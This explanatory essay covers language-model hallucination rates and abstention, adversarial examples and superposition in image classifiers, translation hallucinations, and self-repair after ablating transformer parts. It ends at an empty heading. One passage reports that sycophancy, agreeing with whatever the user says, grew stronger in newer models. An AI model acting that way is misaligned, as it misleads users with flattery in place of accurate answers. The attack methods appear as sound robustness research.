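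Gemini 4 Carbon, on its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, about 4 per cent. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) presents this as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates, which overstates how often it does so. Voss also lists Carbon among the models that answer at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. That leaves at most 55 questions in every 100 without a correct answer, and 4.2 per cent of those is no more than 2.3 wrong answers.

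A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate isn't an achievement in itself. The third-lowest rate, 8 per cent, belongs to a small model called LFM3-1.7B.

Comparing different settings of one model is better than comparing different models, because the weights and training data stay the same. Carbon's rate rises from 4 to 11 per cent between the medium and high settings, so more reasoning made it less cautious about questions it couldn't answer. By contrast, Fable's accuracy rises from 77 to 78 to 79 per cent as its setting goes from high to xhigh to max, and its net score rises from 64 to 65 to 67, so its wrong answers stay at about 12 or 13 per 100.

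Both measures can also improve from one generation to the next. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 57 per cent on an older set of questions. Its hallucination rate was 86 per cent, according to the blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) on arrowtsx.dev. That works out at 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 63 per cent accuracy with a rate of 51 per cent. That is 19 wrong answers per 100. Google's Argon, by contrast, had a rate of only 15 per cent on the same questions, but it got 50 per cent right, five points fewer than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

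Argon's rate is 4 per cent on the new questions, down from 15 per cent on the earlier ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed some questions, added others and corrected those that were ambiguous or mistaken, so faults in the earlier test may have raised Argon's rate.

These results don't strictly test the trade-off claim, because newer models differ from older ones in size, data and much else. The test also measures recall of facts, and a model might score well on it by becoming overcautious on every kind of task, but Carbon did not. In late October 2026 it had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench-Science, in which AI agents carry out 70 scientific research tasks, and on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very difficult questions, half of which test reasoning. These tasks require a model to work things out, and Carbon did so while seldom inventing facts. This is some of the best evidence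 that a network can generalise well and still decline to answer when it lacks the information.

### The end of the invented reference

Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague tested whether chatbots still invent references and show other published weaknesses. They chose 50 widely cited findings about language model behaviour, published between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared in the newer models, after about 16 months on average. The newest models almost never invented references, according to Губайловский's Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026).

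Kalai and Vempala suspected that invented references come from limited capacity. If so, larger models should invent fewer of them. However, a model would also invent fewer if it declined to answer more often.

Voss mentions a public tracker that listed 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. This increase is consistent with the Stanford result, because the count also depends on how many lawyers use chatbots and which models they use.

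Three of the 50 behaviours became stronger, including sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says. Gao and colleagues traced a similar behaviour, over-compliance, to the same neurons as hallucination. If those neurons linked sycophancy and hallucination closely, invented references should not have weakened while sycophancy became stronger. The two behaviours may share some neurons and still respond differently to training.

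### What caution costs

A model that declines doubtful questions will also withhold some answers that would have been right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, explain why good calibration doesn't prevent this. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to withhold. Making that choice well requires discrimination, meaning that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

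The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Published figures for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. For example, one method, which asks the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task.

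Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25 per cent of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5 per cent by declining to answer when its confidence is too low, the model has to discard 52 per cent of its right answers. The loss is about 28 per cent with an AUROC of 0.85, and falls below 5 per cent only with an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher.

The 5 per cent is apparently a share of all questions rather than of the answers given. On that reading, if confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the model loses 52 per cent of its right answers at 0.71 and 27 per cent at 0.85, almost exactly as in the simulation. At 0.71, out of 100 questions, the model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. After declining 59 questions, it gives 36 right answers and five wrong ones, so about 12 per cent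 of its remaining answers are wrong. To reduce that share to 5 per cent, it would have to discard more than 90 per cent of its right answers.

Gemini 4 Carbon seems to do much better than this. On its high setting, it gives 58 right answers and about five wrong ones per 100 questions. Suppose it would have got 75 right if it had to answer everything, a generous assumption given that the most accurate model gets 79. Then it loses 17 of those 75 right answers by declining, or 23 per cent. If it would have got only 65 right, the loss is 11 per cent. The loss may be smaller partly because the test mixes well-known facts with very obscure ones, which are easier to tell apart than questions of equal difficulty. Even so, a loss of 52 per cent is better interpreted as the result of a weak confidence signal than as an unavoidable result of honesty.

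Yona and colleagues are more pessimistic about how far discrimination can improve. They point out that probes, classifiers meant to read from a network's activity whether its answer is true, often fail on new kinds of question. Some false answers also come with high internal confidence. They conclude that the network often lacks the information needed to separate true from false answers. They and Ruscio and Thompson, who found that models reliably detect uncertainty, can both be right because they studied different distinctions. Ruscio and Thompson separated easy questions from ones that have no good answer, while Yona and colleagues are concerned with right and wrong answers to similar questions.

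They propose that models express doubt instead of declining to answer. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning doesn't count. The distinction matters in practice. A chatbot with the gang network's information about Lenny could reply that he is probably a burglar, because the other men who match his description are. The same reply would be reasonable for Lance, and it keeps the whole inference.

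Warnings attached to every answer would be useless, so Yona and colleagues want a model to say "I'm sure" when it would give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" when it might give a different one. A model can in principle meet this standard without access to the truth. The standard would expose guesses that change from one attempt to the next, but not consistent errors, such as the confident wrong guesses from surnames in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

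### Does declining give up generalisation?

Xu grants that a model can avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know", but doesn't think this solves the general problem. Xu separates false memories, which more training can correct, from false generalisations, which are unavoidable in an open-ended world. A machine that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. If it declined every question whose answer wasn't in its records, it would be no better than a database. Adding a detector to filter out false answers doesn't solve the problem either, in Xu's view, because the detector will also be given cases unlike those it was trained on.

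The point about 1 × 2 holds only for a machine that declines everything new. Carbon declines many factual questions but still solves unfamiliar research tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku was generalising when it declined to name Michael Batkin's sport, because this was a suitable response to a name it had presumably never learned anything about. Strangers' birthdays follow no pattern that a network could learn, but questions about strangers contain unfamiliar names, so a network can learn to recognise that it can't answer such questions.

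Xu is also right that a detector has to generalise, and probes have done poorly on new kinds of question. But the detector can still be useful. In the estimate for Carbon with 75 right answers, the model withholds 20 of its 25 wrong answers and 17 of its right ones. It still gives five wrong answers, so it makes 22 mistakes in total, almost as many as the 25 it would make by answering every question. But 17 of the 22 are refusals. For a patient asking about a dose, a refusal is usually much better than a false answer, and a developer who disagrees can lower the threshold.

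Errors are hardest for any detector to catch when the world changes. Xu borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until the day it is slaughtered. No detector trained on the turkey's earlier mornings would have warned of this. However, Xu classes errors caused by a changed environment as outdated knowledge, not hallucinations, so the turkey is an awkward example for the claim that hallucination is inevitable.

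Xu's other example, the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe, fits better. What people could see allowed more than one conclusion, and they chose the wrong one. No learner can be sure of choosing correctly in such a case, but it doesn't have to present its choice as a fact. The generator that had to guess between odd and even lengths could have reported that both were possible, if the rules had allowed that.

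AA-Omniscience can't measure whether language models point out when the evidence supports two answers equally well, because its questions have settled answers. A better test would be to give a model examples that fit two rules equally well, then ask it about a case where the rules disagree. If the model said that the examples support both answers in that case, and still answered where the rules agree, it would have avoided inventing an answer without losing its ability to generalise.

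## Altered images, fragile features and unreadable neurons

Unlike a chatbot, which can decline a question, most image classifiers must give every picture a label from a fixed list. They usually choose correctly, but a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label a truck as a car. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. The mislabelling is a failure of input robustness, because the network is undamaged and the picture still shows a truck.

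Attackers find these changes with the same calculus that trains the network. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attack program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels a little at a time to raise the loss, keeping every pixel close to its original value. In one set of tests in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) allowed each pixel value to change by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255.

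### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Many researchers used to see adversarial examples as aberrations, caused by overfitting or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the classifier responds to real patterns that people don't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. If the label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, the feature is useful when

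E[y f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all pictures. It is also robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that averages 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats is useful for telling them apart. But if an invisible change to the image can shift the feature by 1.2 in either direction, the worst-case average for dogs is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7. The feature is fragile because an attacker can make it indicate the wrong animal.

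Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features help a network classify ordinary pictures by building training sets in which almost no other features could help. They gave each training picture a new label and altered the picture slightly until a standard classifier gave it that label. To a person, a result might look like a dog mislabelled as a cat. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

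| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same new label for a whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most surprising. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify every normal dog as a cat. The new network still got 43.7 per cent of the normal CIFAR-10 pictures right, with ten classes to choose from. It can only have learned this from the tiny alterations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in normal pictures of cats.

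The bottom row is also better evidence than the higher figures above it. Gabriel Goh found that the alterations also shift the visible, robust features slightly towards the new label, which explains a small part of the accuracy with random labels. When every image in a class gets the same new label, the visible features point strongly towards the wrong answer, so they can't explain the result.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, building pictures that kept only the features a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier that did well on both normal and attacked pictures.

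So the same fragile feature helps a network recognise a cat it has never seen and makes it call an altered image of a dog a cat. But the reverse experiment shows that an engineer can remove the fragile features and keep much of the generalisation.

### Five features in two dimensions

These experiments show what a classifier relies on, but not how the network represents it. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of features into a few units and then reconstruct it. With five features and two units, a network kept only the two most important features if all five were usually present. If each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

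Suppose the five features are whiskers, wheels, feathers, windows and flames, with directions 72 degrees apart. To represent a picture, the network multiplies each direction by the amount of that feature and adds the results to get the activations of its two units. To read a feature back, it multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the two products.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readout, whiskers only | Readout, wheels and flames |
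|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Wheels | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Feathers | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Windows | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Flames | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

When a picture contains only whiskers, the readouts for wheels and flames are 0.31 instead of 0. This leakage is called interference. The network removes it by subtracting 0.31 from every readout and replacing negative results with zero. Only the whiskers readout stays above zero, so the answer is correct.

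A burning car has wheels and flames. Their directions partly cancel, and what remains points exactly towards whiskers. After the subtraction, the network misses the wheels and flames and detects whiskers, which are not in the picture. A picture containing only whiskers, at a strength of 0.62, would put the two units in exactly the same state, so no later layer that receives only these units' values can tell the two pictures apart. For this pair, nothing in the layer distinguishes the true answer from the false one, as the identity claim predicts.

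But the error occurs because the network has too few units. With five units, each feature could have its own, and the network would read every combination correctly, including ones that weren't in its training data. The trade-off is between accuracy and the number of units, and adding units doesn't make generalisation worse.

The pentagon is worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present in one picture in 100, independently of the others, only about one picture in 1,000 contains two or more. If each is present in half of all pictures, 81 per cent do. This is why the small networks used superposition only for features that were usually absent.

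The table also shows why such units are hard to read. Unit 2 is positive for wheels and feathers and negative for windows and flames, and no ordinary word describes that combination. Elhage and colleagues call a unit that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic.

Larger networks have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but they also have more to fit in. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, reads 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, and the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights reads more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions.

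### Predicting an attack

If directions overlap, an attacker can change the readout for one feature by adjusting others. For directions spread evenly through the space, the largest effect that a change of a given size can have on one readout is proportional to

√(number of features / number of dimensions)

In the pentagon this is √2.5, or 1.58, compared with 1 for a network with a unit for every feature. Elhage and colleagues measured the effect by attacking their small networks with perturbations a tenth as large as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

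Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, varied superposition more systematically by training 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 units, that differed only in how often the features were present. When attacks were calculated from the geometry, vulnerability correlated with features per dimension at about 0.99. An ordinary attack that follows the loss gave a similar trend, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. The dip probably occurs because a feature in such a pair leaks only a negative signal into its partner, and the network can easily discard that signal.

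These networks do little except store and read overlapping directions, so the geometry nearly guarantees a correlation as high as 0.99. The result confirms that superposition can cause fragility, but it does not establish how much of a real classifier's fragility superposition causes.

Stevinson and colleagues made a more demanding prediction. Their small networks received separate evidence for each class, squeezed it into fewer dimensions and chose the class with the highest readout. To turn an answer from class s into class t, the best change to input i is proportional to

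vᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ)

where vᵢ is the direction of the input and wₛ and wₜ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes.

In the pentagon, the formula for making the network mistake whiskers for wheels lowers whiskers by 0.69, raises wheels by 0.69, raises feathers by 1.12 and lowers flames by 1.12. The attack therefore changes the two irrelevant features more than the two relevant ones. A picture that contains only whiskers has no flames to reduce, so the attacker can change only the other features. Changing the amounts to 0.78 for whiskers, 0.22 for wheels and 0.35 for feathers is enough for a tie. Any further change in the same direction makes the network classify the picture as wheels, although it contains more than three times as much whisker as wheel.

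Real attacks on the small networks changed the inputs in directions close to those the formula predicted. On a scale where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones, the similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

The formula also helps explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks all arranged their classes in nearly the same way and 98 per cent of attacks carried over. The figure was only 5 per cent when the inputs varied independently and the arrangements differed.

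They then tested larger image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that changed the predicted label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, as expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when this layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

The drop to 0.16 both supports the theory and limits it. Interference explains the attacks well where there is a lot of it, but the classifiers' resistance to attack stayed low whether the layer was narrow or wide, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026). If interference in that layer had been the main cause, widening the layer should have helped. The cause might be overlap in earlier layers or something else. Stevinson and colleagues say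 only that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### What robust training throws away

The usual defence is adversarial training, which alters inputs to fool the network as it learns and trains it to give the right answers for them. In Gorton and Lewis's small networks, this reduced both vulnerability to attack and the number of features per dimension.

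*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers an explanation that connects this to Ilyas and colleagues' fragile features. Elimadi used the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 units, but made 30 features strong and 70 weak. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. Ordinary training kept all 100 at two of those levels. A network that stores fewer features has less overlap between them.

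The design of the experiment made this result very likely. A strong feature could reach a value of 6, and a weak one at most 0.2. The attacks had a size of about 1, a tenth of the average size of the input. This was several times what an attacker needed to erase or fake any weak feature, so keeping the weak features would have been pointless. Dropping them also added little to the reconstruction error, because all 70 together made up only about 0.3 per cent of the total squared signal that the network had to reconstruct.

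In photographs the fragile features are worth much more. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) gives the accuracy on normal pictures of classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training:

| Network | Ordinary training | Mildest adversarial training | Second strongest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 69.9% | 53.1% | 45.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 75.7% | 62.8% | 56.1% |

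The strongest adversarial training lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 24 percentage points and the larger ResNet-50's by about 20. Dropped features may not explain the whole loss, since adversarial training is also a harder problem for the same number of weights. Even a large loss of accuracy brings limited protection. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), a hardened ImageNet classifier was 59 per cent accurate on normal pictures but only about 27 per cent accurate under attack.

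Generalisation and input robustness overlap, but fragile features create a clear trade-off between them. A fragile feature improves accuracy on new photographs from the same source as the training data but reduces it on deliberately altered photographs.

The trade-off isn't universal, though. The mildest adversarial training barely reduced accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial task that a classifier could solve with perfect accuracy and robustness, but standard training always produces a fragile classifier. The fragility in that case comes from the training method, and adversarial training removes it without reducing accuracy.

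### Other ways to fool a network

Attacks can work without fragile features or superposition. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they mostly compute weighted sums. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If a unit adds them all with weights of +1 or −1, an attacker who changes each number by 0.01 in the right direction shifts the total by about 31. This works even on a network with a single feature, where no other feature can interfere.

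Other attacks seem to exploit flaws in one particular network. Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool one classifier but not others, and a new network can't learn anything useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept such flaws as a separate source of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases adversarial bugs and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights.

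The papers on features and on superposition are largely compatible, despite their titles. A pattern can be fragile because it is faint in the picture, or because its direction overlaps with many others inside the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can even explain the mislabelled pictures. In the pentagon, the best attack towards wheels adds a little of the real wheel feature, and a new network could learn from that. Gorton and Lewis have not shown that this accounts for the 43.7 per cent, and the fragile features might instead be faint textures that each have their own dimension.

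Their evidence from a real classifier is indirect, because nobody can count the features of ResNet-18. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild another network's activity using a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. The activity of robust classifiers was easier to rebuild, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They say they can't think of another explanation, but one possibility is that a classifier that ignores fine texture has simpler activity, which would be easier to rebuild even if no two features overlapped. Shi and colleagues also warn that other factors could affect this measure.

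Another experiment with sparse autoencoders reached a different result. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured each dictionary direction's share pᵢ of the total activity and calculated an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 50 if 50 directions are equally active, and close to 1 if one of them dominates. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units.

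Adversarial training raised F on easy tasks with two classes, at most doubling it, and lowered it by up to 60 per cent on tasks with ten classes. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one that is short of capacity has to drop some. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes and was probably short of capacity. Their conclusion also means that more superposition doesn't always make a network more fragile.

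### Why units are hard to read

Many people think neural networks are unreadable because they have to fit many features into few units, and so mix the features together. Elhage and colleagues provide good evidence that this can happen. They trained networks with 40 units to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. Each unit was used for one feature when the features were always present, but for many when each feature was present one time in 1,000.

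But a network with plenty of capacity can be just as hard to read. Suppose two features share two units, and their directions are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the units' axes. Each feature then changes each unit by 0.71, up or down, so both units respond to both features. The features still don't interfere, and the network can recover each one perfectly. A researcher who looked along the features' directions could also read both perfectly.

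Shi and colleagues mention two further causes. Units can become polysemantic by chance during training even when there is room for each feature to have its own unit. Noise during training can also make a network spread each feature over several units. They say that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. They also cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction share a coherent theme about as often as those that most strongly activate a trained unit. A unit that seems to have a clear meaning may therefore not have one.

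Gurnee and colleagues, whose work the survey also describes, found some of the best evidence for mixing in a real language model. They looked for units that respond to a particular compound word. Single units responded to the compound but also to unrelated phrases, while the sum of three units distinguished it from other phrases almost perfectly. The network had spread the word over several shared units, as distributed representation implies. This doesn't prove that the network has more features than units.

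An experiment by Bereska and colleagues suggests that superposition and fault tolerance compete, although superposition is often expected to bring fault tolerance. Dropout is a training method that switches off random units so that the network learns to work without any particular one. In the experiment, dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half. They propose that a feature must occupy several units to survive dropout, which leaves less room for other features. The network becomes more tolerant of damage by storing fewer features, and its units can remain polysemantic.

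Generalisation doesn't seem to need superposition either. Bereska and colleagues trained a small network on addition in which the sum starts again from 0 after 52. It memorised the training examples long before it could solve new ones. When it began to generalise, the effective number of features dropped sharply. Storing many separate sums takes more features than applying one rule. In small transformers that reversed or sorted sequences, the number of features never rose above the number of units, however much the experimenters compressed the networks.

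Robust classifiers tend to be easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis take this as support for their theory, since less superposition should make individual units easier to understand. Bereska and colleagues found that some networks gained features when they became robust, which makes this argument less convincing. They suggest that robust training may replace incomprehensible shortcuts with features closer to human concepts.

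That would be a separate cause of opacity, because even a fragile feature with its own unit might be a faint texture that nobody has a name for. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a classifier relies on such features, no explanation of its answers can be both faithful and meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), however, finds that some fragile features are entangled with robust ones and may be easier to interpret than the attacks suggest.

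So neurons can be hard to read for at least two reasons. The network may have too few units to keep its features separate, and some features are strange in themselves. Adding units would help with mixed features but could leave the strange ones just as hard to understand. Robust training removes many strange features, but the network loses the accuracy they provided.

### One extra word

An image classifier can only choose from its list of labels, so misreading a truck isn't much like inventing a biography. A translation system writes its own sentences. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether a small change to a German sentence could make such a system produce fluent but unrelated English.

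They suspected that memorised sentences would be the most vulnerable. To identify these, they trained ten networks on different random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs. A sentence counted as strongly memorised if networks that had trained on it translated it much better than networks that hadn't. They took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, and added 30 common words to the front of each, one at a time. They recorded a hallucination when an added word changed an adequate translation into one that shared almost nothing with it.

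| Sentences | With at least one hallucination | Hallucinations in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most memorised | 51 | 431 |
| 100 random | 1 | 1 |

The size of the gap depends on how one measures memorisation. When Raunak and colleagues counted only exact matches with the reference translation, 8 memorised sentences and 4 random ones produced hallucinations. Their two other measures both gave a large gap.

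This counts against the idea that hallucination is a by-product of generalisation. The system could translate most of the random sentences without having seen them, and it was also robust on these sentences, since an extra word rarely made it hallucinate. It hallucinated more often when a word was added to a sentence whose translation it had memorised.

However, memorisation may have been hiding a weakness rather than causing the hallucination. By definition, a strongly memorised sentence is one that the system translates badly unless that sentence was in its training data. The extra word may have prevented the system from using what it had memorised, leaving it to rely on its general ability, which was never good enough for that sentence. A comparison with equally difficult sentences that the system had not memorised would help to decide between the two explanations.

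A memorised output can be very stable once the network reaches it and still be hard to reach from a slightly different input. This may explain why the result also seems to contradict the experiments with image generators, in which memorised images survived the most noise. Those generators started from a noisy copy of the image itself, whereas the translation system has to get from a German sentence to an English one, and it had memorised the link between them.

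Language models are also sensitive to small additions. Irrelevant sentences like the one about the Honda Civic often changed Llama-3's answers but lowered its accuracy only slightly. In the translation system, by contrast, a single word ruined previously good translations.

*Signal in the Noise* (2025) looks for interference in language models more directly, by manipulating features that overlap with a target feature but have an unrelated meaning and measuring how the model's expression of the target changes. The paper reports that patterns of interference carry over from one model to another, much as attacks do between image classifiers with similar geometry. An interference error in a language model should resemble the burning car, with two topics that rarely occur together bringing up an unrelated third. Raul's Java and the stranger's birthday are different because the false answer is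 the kind of thing the question asks for.

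## Language models with layers, heads or weights removed

Adversarial attacks alter the input to an intact network. Researchers have also tested the reverse, giving ordinary text to language models with parts removed. The damaged reading network of the 1980s answered with whole wrong words, but it had only 40 words to choose from. A language model can write about almost anything, so damage could affect its correct answers quite differently from its made-up ones.

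### A running sum

For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. Each part reads the list, computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the old one. After the last layer, the list is therefore a sum:

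final list = starting values + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂ + …

The network normalises this list by dividing it by a number S that reflects the list's overall size. It then converts the result into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

Because the list is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each part adds to a token's score, which is the part's direct effect. Later parts also take what it added as input, so removing it changes their contributions too. The total effect of an ablation includes all these changes. If a part adds 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, changes elsewhere have made up the other 0.3. Self-repair here means this kind of compensation without retraining.

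### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the score of the token the intact model ranked first. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its output for a different prompt, and repeated this with 15 different prompts.

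They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since losing a layer should also deprive later layers of information. It was smaller for most prompts and layers. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 added more to the leading token's score than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

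Kevin Wang and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in GPT-2 in 2022 and suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that switches off random units. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. A language model in normal use also never loses a layer, so using weights to prepare for that seems wasteful. McGrath and colleagues guessed that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that still work when this happens, but they didn't test the idea.

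### Single heads

Removing a whole attention layer is drastic, because each layer contains several heads that respond to different things in the text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed one head at a time from Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of ordinary text, and did similar tests on other models. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the removal, which is called self-repair. Self-repair was incomplete on average, but it ranged across tokens from almost none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case the model did better without the head.

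Part of the compensation came from normalisation. If S is the normalising number before the ablation and S′ the number after it, and no later part changes, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the missing head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The new score is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. More than half of the loss has disappeared because the list got smaller and the network divided it by a smaller number, not because any head or neuron responded. Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of normalisation at around 30 per cent, but they warn that this is only a rough guide.

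Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to erasure neurons, which subtract some of what earlier parts of the model have added. If a head adds 1 logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, together they add 0.3. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron of the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least a tenth of the tested head's contribution in over 40 per cent of cases. In a smaller model they examined more closely, different neurons did this for different prompts. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

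### Opposition in the intact network

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single explanation after all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights to judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in only one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues didn't delete these core neurons. They moved their activity in steps from its normal value (λ = 1) through the midpoint (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much various later parts contributed to the original verdict. Within this range, the contributions followed a straight line:

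contribution = own + γλ

A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. If own is 0 and γ is −0.4, the part opposes the verdict by 0.4 in the intact model, contributes nothing at the midpoint, and supports the verdict by 0.4 after a full swap. γ is the same throughout, but someone who compared only the intact model with the full swap would see the contribution rise by 0.8 and might call it repair.

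The core neurons could influence 81 later parts. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two other values with a typical error of 9 per cent of the range. The connection weights alone also predicted fairly well which slopes would be steep.

This is good evidence that much of what looks like a response to damage already happens in the undamaged network. It is weaker evidence that no part acts as a backup. A straight line rules out a part that switches on only when the signal is lost, but a backup that contributes more as the signal weakens would also give a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues also studied a single task and chose parts whose weights were linked to words for truth and falsehood. In their experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5 per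 cent of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda found, probably because swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shrink the running sum as removing a head does.

Parts of a network very often oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer reversed more of it. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added something similar instead. An ablation study would record this as self-repair.

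The pattern was absent 5 per cent of the way through the training of OLMo-7B and had begun to appear by 21 per cent, so the network learns it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several readings of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they haven't tested this. This can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair without the pattern.

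### Larger models make up less of the loss

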